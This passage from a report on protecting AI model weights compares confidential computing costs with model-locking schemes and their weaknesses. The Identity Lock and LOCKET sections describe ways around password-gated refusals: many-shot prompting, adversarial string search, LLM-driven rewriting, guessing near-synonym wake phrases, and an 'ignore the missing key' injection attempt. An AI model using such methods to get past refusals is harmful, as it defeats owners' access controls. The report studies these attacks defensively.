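| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | Four B200s | June 2026 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | Eight B200s | June 2026 | About 3% |
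| Two models of about 40 billion parameters, training | Eight B200s | June 2026 | 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B's speed fell from 994 text tokens a second to 820, a drop of 17.5%, which they report as 21.1%. Their figure is still useful for budgeting because a provider would need 21.1% more processors to serve the same traffic. At $24 an hour for eight H100s, that adds about $5 an hour.

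The wide range for the B200 comes mainly from software. The main processor sends the AI chip a series of commands for each step of the answer, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command:

> extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 commands per step, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software that bundles the commands incurs this delay far less often. In a simplified test program, bundling cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

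The standard software for running Qwen3-8B normally copies each finished text token back to the main processor while the AI chip starts the next step. In confidential mode, the chip had to wait for the copy. Adapted software removed most of that wait.

A second slowdown occurs when several chips share a model, because they have to encrypt what they send one another. This explains why MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four chips than on eight. The loss is also larger for short answers, at about 14% on eight chips with answers of 256 text tokens. Loading the weights is much slower too, at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6. If a 500 GB model is split evenly among eight chips that load at the same time, loading takes about 18 seconds instead of just over one, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for days.

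Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, so they have a reason to favour the lower numbers, but they compared both modes on the same machine and published the bad results along with the good ones. I find their explanation of the performance loss convincing, and I expect a provider with skilled engineers to get close to their best figures. A company that only switches on confidential mode may lose far more performance. Neither team tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

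### From RAND's 2024 judgement to use in 2026

RAND's experts supported confidential computing, although RAND called it "still nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. That description is now out of date. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with H100s, and in September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere added the technology to its existing Model Vault service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models, so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data.

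Hardware with this protection is now large enough for the largest models. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to protect a whole rack, with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. On 21 October NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models use other companies' dedicated servers while keeping the model and data protected, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

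Most of this is better evidence for protecting customers' data than for protecting weights. Cohere's product keeps customers' text from Cohere, and NVIDIA offers a service to leading developers, who may not use it for their best models. Launching a product also doesn't by itself meet RAND's conditions for level 4. The enclave must resist physical attacks, which AI chips did not do in 2024, and it may run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

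Leading developers also use several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. If a company protects Claude's weights on one kind of chip but leaves them readable on another, a thief will target the readable copy.

Training leaves readable copies too, unless it also takes place in enclaves. Based on the B200 figures, training in enclaves would add roughly $10 million to a $78 million training run. The real cost could be higher because large runs use many servers, a setup Asad and Grunseid did not test. It is cheaper to train on well-guarded ordinary machines, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the originals, but the company then has to find every backup and every copy that researchers made during training.

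## Models that work only with a secret key

Confidential computing depends on approved hardware, whereas a model lock is part of the model and should work on any machine. If *k* is the secret key, the designer wants a locked model *L* that behaves like this:

> *L*(*k*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*), if *k* is the right key
>
> *L*(*k*, *x*) = a useless answer, otherwise

Requiring a secret key resembles the gateway's check on an access token, but a thief who holds all of *L* could delete a separate line of code that tested the key. Some researchers therefore withhold or encrypt part of the weights, and others train the model to answer properly only when a secret accompanies the input.

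### Withholding the largest weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock called AdaLoc that withholds weights. It relies on a small share of a network's weights usually accounting for much of its performance. For each neuron, a unit that combines several inputs into one number, the owner adds up the sizes of its weights, ignoring plus and minus signs. The owner then picks the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest totals.

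Let *S* be the set of positions those weights occupy. The key is a list of the positions and their true values:

> *k* = {(*i*, *w*ᵢ) for every *i* in *S*}

The owner distributes a copy in which every weight in the chosen set *S* is zero and the rest are unchanged. A program unlocks the model by writing the true values back. AdvParams, an earlier lock, distorts the chosen weights with calculated errors instead of setting them to zero.

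For example, a toy model with four weights multiplies each weight by one number from a photo, adds the results, and labels the photo "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The second and fourth weights are the key. Photo 1 is (1, 2, 1, 1) and photo 2 is (1, 0, 1, 1).

| Version | Weights | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, −2.0, 0.2, 1.5 | −2.2, dog | 1.8, cat |
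| Locked | 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, cat | 0.3, cat |
| Updated, with the new key | 0.1, −1.6, 0.2, 1.9 | −1.0, dog | 2.2, cat |

The locked copy gives both photos the same score, so it can't tell them apart. The last row shows what is new in AdaLoc. When the owner retrains the model for a new task, only the weights in *S* change, so customers keep the locked file they already have and the owner sends them a new key.

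Real models behaved much like the toy one. Without the key, an image model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, compared with 1% for random guessing. A language model's accuracy at sorting news stories into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the collapse. If the owner removes the largest weights in each of *H* layers, a fraction *α* of each layer's total, an upper limit on how much the model's outputs vary shrinks to at most (1 − *α*)ᴴ of its former value. With 12 layers and an *α* of 5%, that is 54%. But a model whose outputs vary half as much may still work, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the highest score on top. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the lock works than the theorem is.

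### What an update does to a lock

Companies often retrain a model after distributing it, and retraining destroys older locks. Wang, Ma and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 image model that recognised handwritten digits, then retrained the locked copy for three other tasks. The table shows its accuracy without the key, except in the last two rows.

| Lock | Digits, before retraining | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
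|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10.62% | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 10.00% | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 10.00% | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.00% | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |
| AdaLoc with the key | 98.29% | 92.60% | 91.26% | 88.88% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

With the three older locks, retraining adjusted the weights outside the key until they made up for the missing key weights. AdaLoc avoids this because the owner freezes the weights outside the key and stores everything the model learns in the key.

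The effect on accuracy for honest customers varies by task. On image tasks, changing only 5% of the weights worked about as well as retraining all of them, and sometimes better. Accuracy depended on which 5% the owner chose. For one model on CIFAR-100, it was 81.14% with the largest weights, 51.90% with a random 5% and 28.42% with the smallest. Results were worse on language tasks. On a test of sentiment in tweets, DeBERTa scored 74.5% with full retraining and 66.2% when only the key could change.

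### A thief who retrains the locked copy

The owner promises to change only the key, but a thief can retrain every weight in the file. The table's first three rows show how well a locked model can recover when someone retrains it with plenty of data.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested this attack on AdaLoc, giving the attacker up to 20% of the data for each task. The attacker's best accuracy was 28.3% on clothing, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, far below the accuracy with the key.

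These numbers look too low to be the best a thief could do. The clothing set has 60,000 training images, so 20% is 12,000. Simple methods trained from scratch on that many of these images usually get more than 80% right. A thief with the same data would do better without the stolen file, which suggests the attack was weak. A stronger test would try several ways of filling in the zeros before retraining and give the attacker all the data, as in the tests of the older locks.

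The paper also cites an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. Guessing the exact missing values may take that long, but a thief needs only values that work. For an expensive model, the important question is how much of the original training cost a thief saves by starting with 95% of the weights. These results can't settle that for large language models, because Wang, Ma and colleagues tested only models that classify images or text. They list models that generate text as future work and say such models might need a different set of key weights.

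### One encrypted file with keys for different tasks

Some customers should have only part of a model. A hospital may need a model's medical knowledge but not its ability to write code. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a model once and gives each customer keys only for the tasks that customer may use.

The developer first measures how strongly each neuron responds to text from each task. Let *I*(*t*, *n*) be the average response of neuron *n* to task *t*. The neuron's score for that task is:

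> score = *I*(*t*, *n*) − *λ* × (its largest average response to any other task)

If *λ* is 1, a neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.8 on medicine scores 0.1 for code. Another that averages 0.7 on code and 0.1 on medicine scores 0.6, so the developer treats it as more specific to code. The developer picks neurons from the highest score down until they account for a set share of the total.

Some neurons are still important for two tasks. SecNeuron puts these in a separate group with its own key, which a customer with permission for either task can obtain. Neurons not selected for any task form a common group, open to any customer with permission for at least one task. A second layer of encryption releases each group's key to customers who meet a rule, such as "is a hospital and has a licence". The customer's software then decrypts the neurons it has keys for and deletes the others, because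 their scrambled values would disrupt the rest of the model.

Encrypting the file for the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT-6.7B took 137 seconds and only had to be done once. After that, changing a customer's permissions meant sending them 694 bytes, whereas a developer without this system would have to send a new 6.4 GB file.

The next table gives the percentage of text tokens that each model predicted correctly. Italics mark tasks for which the customer had no key.

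| Model and permitted tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, all five | 47.2 | 60.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, health, maths and stories | 46.3 | *28.9* | *25.0* | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| OPT-6.7B, none | *0* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *0* |
| Gemma-2-27B, all five | 54.0 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, email, maths and stories | *27.8* | 60.0 | *50.8* | 85.0 | 59.4 |

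Wang, Du and colleagues summarise their results as under 25% accuracy on forbidden tasks and a loss of at most 2% on permitted ones, but some of their own figures fall outside these limits. Without the key, Gemma still predicted half the text tokens in code correctly, and OPT lost almost four percentage points on maths that it was allowed to do. They reply that a model can guess many text tokens in a program and still be unable to write one that works, and they show Gemma producing nonsense when asked for code. One failed program is weak evidence, though, and running several hundred generated programs would have settled the question. In a separate test on malicious code, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%.

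SecNeuron makes a stolen model hard to use without any keys. It encrypts the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical language model. Replacing those by retraining might cost nearly as much as training a new model. The strength of the encryption is not entirely clear, because the published algorithm lists 64-bit keys, which the AES cipher doesn't support, while the security estimate is based on 128-bit keys.

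A customer with one key is in a much better position, because disabling a single task removes only about 12% of the feed-forward neurons and leaves everything else readable. A customer with permission for stories could retrain the decrypted model on code and might recover much of what was missing. Wang, Du and colleagues did not test this attack. They proved that customers can't combine their keys to derive the key for a task that none of them has, but the proof doesn't cover retraining. Customers whose permissions together cover every task can also rebuild the whole model, a problem the team leaves to the access rules or to protected hardware.

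The number of tasks is also limited, because each needs enough neurons of its own that removing them disables the task. If each task takes about 15% of the model, as in these experiments, the model has room for six.

### M-LOCK and the pattern in the corner

Other locks leave every weight in place and train the model to depend on a secret in its input. Ren and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2021 with M-LOCK. They added a small pattern of bright pixels, usually in the bottom right corner, to half the training images and kept the correct labels. They left the other half unmarked and gave those images wrong labels. The trained model classified images correctly only when they carried the pattern.

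One rejected design used two networks, one good and one bad, and a third that looked for the pattern and chose between them. It was rejected because a thief could keep only the good network. Training one network to do both jobs leaves no separate good network for a thief to keep.

The team tried three ways of choosing the wrong labels. The table shows accuracy with one of its two patterns.

| Wrong label | CIFAR-10, with pattern | CIFAR-10, without | Traffic signs, with pattern | Traffic signs, without |
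|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | 89.5% | 10.2% | 86.3% | 6.3% |
| The next one on the list | 89.9% | 1.5% | 87.0% | 2.0% |
| A random one | 90.4% | 8.1% | 96.3% | 49.4% |

An ordinary model scored 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on traffic signs. With M-LOCK, customers lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the owner had to choose between clearly lower accuracy for customers and a lock that let a thief identify half the signs.

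The second row is probably the weakest lock, even though its 1.5% accuracy is far below the 10% that guessing would score on CIFAR-10. A model that has learned to give the next label on the list is almost always wrong in the same way, so a thief who notices can recover the correct labels by moving every answer back one place. Accuracy close to random guessing is a better sign than accuracy close to zero, because a lock should make the answers uninformative.

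A visible pattern is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees one authorised image can copy the pattern onto others. Ren and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could find the pattern by searching or remove the lock by retraining. Their paper is best read as an early demonstration that one network can learn two behaviours, and it provides little evidence about security.

### Identity Lock and its wake phrase

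*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. The secret is a phrase at the start of the prompt, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", like the words that wake a voice assistant. The method was designed for a company that pays a provider to fine-tune (further train) a model on its private data and then uses the model through an API key. If the API key leaks, a thief who doesn't have the phrase should get only refusals.

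The company splits its training examples. In 90% of them it puts the phrase before the question and keeps the right answer. In the other 10% it leaves the question alone and changes the answer to "Sorry, I don't know." With *p* as the phrase and *v* as the weights during training, the company reduces the total:

> loss(*v*) = −Σ log *P*(right answer | *p* + question; *v*) − Σ log *P*(refusal | question; *v*)

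None of the training examples pairs a question without the phrase with its right answer, since that would teach the model to answer anyone.

The team locked six open models and tested them on XieZhi, a large set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the lock and phrase | Questions answered without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
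| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 68.5% | 0.72% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 49.7% | 3.66% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.6% | 78.0% | 0.03% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 67.5% | 67.3% | 0.20% |
| GLM-4 9B | 82.0% | 82.1% | 0.09% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.1% | 61.5% | 0.27% |

The lock was less reliable elsewhere. On a second set of exam questions, GLM-4 answered 14% without the phrase and Mistral answered 11%.

The most realistic test used GPT-4o mini, which the team locked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On one part of XieZhi, the model answered 1% of questions without the phrase and was 77% accurate with it, compared with 70% after ordinary training. On medical conversations, it answered 19% without the phrase, which is a poor result for a lock meant to protect confidential material, because a thief can keep asking.

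Unlike a gateway checking the hash of an API key, the model also doesn't check the phrase for an exact match. Su and colleagues tried to unlock two models with words they hadn't used in training.

| Real secret | Word tried | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% |
| Vivid | Lively | 99.81% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.09% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17.29% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81% |
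| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.19% |
| SylphicMind | Spark | 0% |

They conclude that invented words are safer than ordinary ones, and that repeated wrong guesses would be easy to spot. Invented words are safer, but one of the three near-synonyms of "SylphicMind" still unlocked the model almost completely. Wrong guesses are easy to spot only when the model is hosted. Someone who has the file can try every word in a dictionary on their own machine, where nobody else will see the refusals.

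### Getting past a refusal

A model that refuses to answer without a password still contains the knowledge needed to answer. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) tried to extract that knowledge without the password. They rated Identity Lock as vulnerable, but the lock they attacked was a generic password lock that they had trained in a similar way to Identity Lock.

The simplest attack on a maths model with its maths ability locked was to fill the prompt with examples of a model answering, which worked 57% of the time. A program that searches for strings of characters likely to prevent a refusal succeeded 87% of the time. Two methods that use another language model to keep rewriting the request reached 91% and 95%. These rates somewhat overstate how much ability was stolen, because He and colleagues counted any reply that lacked words such as "sorry" as a success, whether or not the maths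 was correct. Even if half the replies were wrong, the attacks would still have recovered a lot of the locked ability.

These attacks don't change the weights, but a thief with the file can also retrain the model on ordinary questions and answers without the phrase. He and colleagues report that earlier researchers reactivated locked abilities this way when they had access to the weights. Su and colleagues did not test retraining, since their thief has only an API key. One of their data sets has 817 questions in all, so at most 82 refusals were enough to teach the model its lock, which suggests that undoing it may take few more examples than that.

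The lock proposed by He and colleagues needs no password. The provider identifies the customer in the usual way, then attaches small add-ons that make the model refuse subjects the customer hasn't paid for. The same four attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. This works well for a hosted model but doesn't help against weight theft, because the underlying model is unlocked and a thief can run it without the add-ons.

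### LOCKET's choice between two adapters

A different system called LOCKET protects private details that a model has learned from an organisation's records. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The revealing adapter learns from the raw records, and the masking adapter learns from a version in which software has replaced names and other personal details with "[MASK]".

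A request then goes through the model twice:

1. The organisation's software puts the key, a random string of 20 letters and digits, at the start of the prompt. The model treats the whole string as a single text token.
2. The model processes the prompt, and a small network called the router reads the numbers the model has computed at the key's position.
3. The router picks the revealing adapter if it recognises the key, and the masking adapter otherwise.
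4. The software removes the key, attaches the chosen adapter and runs the model again to produce the answer.

The router picks an adapter *a* with extra weights Δₐ, and the answer is *f*(*x*; *w* + Δₐ). The first pass adds less than 4% to the total time.

This avoids the main weakness of Identity Lock. In these models, the numbers computed at each position depend only on the text token there and the ones before it, so nothing a user writes after the key, such as "ignore the missing key", can affect the router's choice. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried 3,922 prompts, including attempts to trick the model, and the router chose correctly every time. They also put each of the model's 128,259 text tokens in the key's place, and only the real key selected the revealing adapter. A 20-character key has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so guessing it isn't practical.

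One test for leaks removes a person's name from sentences in European court cases and gives the model 50 candidate names. The attacker picks the name that the model rates most likely. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Model | Correct names with the key | Correct names without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |
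| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |

The masking adapter greatly reduces the attack's success but doesn't bring it down to chance. Some of the remaining success may come from clues in the sentence, such as a person's nationality, rather than from memorised records.

Masking does less to hide whether a particular document was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, an attacker scored 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it. When the second adapter was instead trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, the score without the key fell to 0.50. An adapter's safety is therefore limited by its training data and method, even when a router controls access to it.

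LOCKET's base model works normally without a key, and the design isn't meant to make a stolen model useless. Someone who also takes the adapter files can attach the revealing adapter directly and skip the router. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say their design does not cover authorised insiders or attackers who hold the adapters.

### OML and permission for each input

A user who has the key to a locked model can usually keep using it without further permission. Cheng and colleagues instead propose OML, which would require the owner to approve each use. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anyone can run the model locally, its owner can charge for each use, and the model enforces the owner's rules.

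The user computes *h*(*x*), a short code derived from the input *x*, and sends it to the owner. If the owner agrees, the owner uses a secret key to produce a permission *p*ₓ that works only for that input. The user then runs the model on both:

> *M*′(*x*, *p*ₓ) is within a small error of *M*(*x*)
>
> *M*′(*x*, *p*) is far from *M*(*x*), for any invalid *p*

A stolen permission gets only one answer from the locked model, whereas a stolen wake phrase or API key works for any question. The owner could also cut off a customer who has the model file by refusing to issue the next permission.

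If *h*(*x*) is a hash, the owner can count and bill requests but can't tell a question about cooking from one about explosives, and so can't enforce rules about what users ask. If *h*(*x*) reveals enough to judge the question, the user loses some of the privacy that running the model locally was supposed to provide. Either way, the user has to contact the owner for every input, so the model can't work offline.

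Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions. Each permitted answer is also an example for training an imitation, as in distillation. Their formula puts the number of answers that would let an attacker learn the model at:

> *N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

In this formula, *d* measures the model's complexity, *ε* is the error the attacker will accept, *δ* is the chance of failure, and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. An owner who sells permissions in bulk therefore gradually gives buyers the answers they need to approximate the model.

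The paper also proves that full OML would be possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading it reveals nothing useful about how it works. This route is theoretical, and the paper compares the remaining work with the decades researchers spent making homomorphic encryption practical.

Cheng and colleagues have built a more modest version, OML 1.0, which relies on fingerprinting. This generally means training a model to give secret answers to secret questions, so that its owner can recognise a copy by asking them. Financial penalties give users a reason to pay for what they use. The researchers call this "next-day security" because the owner finds out about misuse afterwards.

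As the paper defines the terms, OML 1.0 can make a model monetizable but not loyal, because loyalty requires blocking a forbidden answer before the model produces it. Fingerprinting might catch a company that sells access to a leaked model, because the owner can pose as a customer and ask the secret questions. It does nothing about a government that runs stolen weights in a sealed building. The threat of losing a deposit also does not deter a thief who never signed up and so never paid one.

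### Four people who might hold the model

The table compares the locks. "Retrains" means that the thief has suitable data and computing power as well as the file.

| Lock | Thief with only the file | Thief who retrains it | Customer with a valid key | Insider with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoc | Nearly random answers | At most 28% accuracy in a weak test | The whole model | The whole model |
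| SecNeuron | Nothing usable | Untested | The permitted tasks, and a good start on the others | The whole model |
| M-LOCK | Wrong labels, some of them reversible | Untested | The whole model | The whole model |
| Identity Lock | Refusals, until a guess or a trick works | Untested, but probably the whole model | The whole model | The whole model |
| LOCKET (2026) | A working base model, and the private details if the file includes the adapters | The same | The private details, until the owner changes the key | The base model, and the private details if the insider has the records |
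| OML 1.0 | A working model that the owner may recognise | A working model, perhaps without its fingerprint | A working model | The model without a fingerprint |

None of the locks stops the insider in the last column, because the owner has to train the model before locking it. An employee who copies the original weights gets a model without a lock. Locking can still reduce the number of employees able to do this if the company deletes the original and gives most staff only the locked version, but the protection then depends on the access limits that RAND recommends for any valuable weights.

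A customer with a valid key is nearly as hard to control. Once AdaLoc's values are back in ordinary memory, the customer can save the complete weights to a file and post it. With Identity Lock, the customer only needs to post the phrase. So neither lock would have stopped the employee who leaked Miqu, unless protected hardware had kept the key from that employee.

The locks are most useful against a thief who has only the file, but ordinary encryption already protects against that thief. The thief can't retrain weights that are encrypted, whereas AdaLoc leaves 95% of them readable. Wang, Ma and colleagues have a reason to prefer a partial lock on phones and other small devices, whose secure memory is often only about 10 MB. A 5% key might fit there when a whole model would not. But if the rest of the model runs outside that memory, the device's owner may be able to watch the numbers going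 into and out of the protected part and solve for the missing weights, unless the design also disguises those numbers.

The provider of a large hosted model can rent enclaves big enough to hold all the weights, so encrypting the whole file looks simpler and safer.

### The objection that a key is one more secret to steal

A thief who steals a model that works only with a secret key must also steal the key, but someone who can reach the weights may be able to reach the key too. Designers of these models have several ways to address this problem.

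Wang, Ma and colleagues propose keeping the key in protected hardware, releasing it only to users who prove their identity, and changing it after every update so that an old key doesn't open the new version. This is sensible, but changing the key doesn't protect a version that has already been stolen, because a thief who has the locked file and its key can keep using that version indefinitely.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy treat a stolen key like any other stolen credential. The organisation replaces it and retrains the small router, without changing the model or the adapters. This works well while the model is on the organisation's own servers, but the router in a copy elsewhere still accepts the old key.

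Su and colleagues argue that even a thief who learns the wake phrase has to keep using the owner's name, which would make it hard to run a rival service. This is the least convincing reply, because the thief's software can automatically add "Hey! SylphicMind!" to every prompt without showing it to customers.

Locking a model with a secret key helps its owner if the model file and the key are hard to steal together, because a thief needs both. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the locked file in a given year and an independent 10% chance of stealing the key. The chance of losing both that year is 1%. If one administrator's account can access both, the chance may still be 10%. At a company that hosts its own model, the inference servers need the file and the key at the same time, so an intruder on those servers can take both unless the hardware prevents it.

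AdaLoc's key is also much larger than a password. For a model with one trillion parameters, a key made up of 5% of the weights takes up 100 GB at 16 bits per weight. Moving that much data over a connection of 1 megabit a second takes about nine days, so a company that watches its outgoing data has a chance to notice. If the locked file is already public, a thief has to copy out only a twentieth as much data as without the lock, and the company has to guard the key as carefully as it would have guarded the weights.
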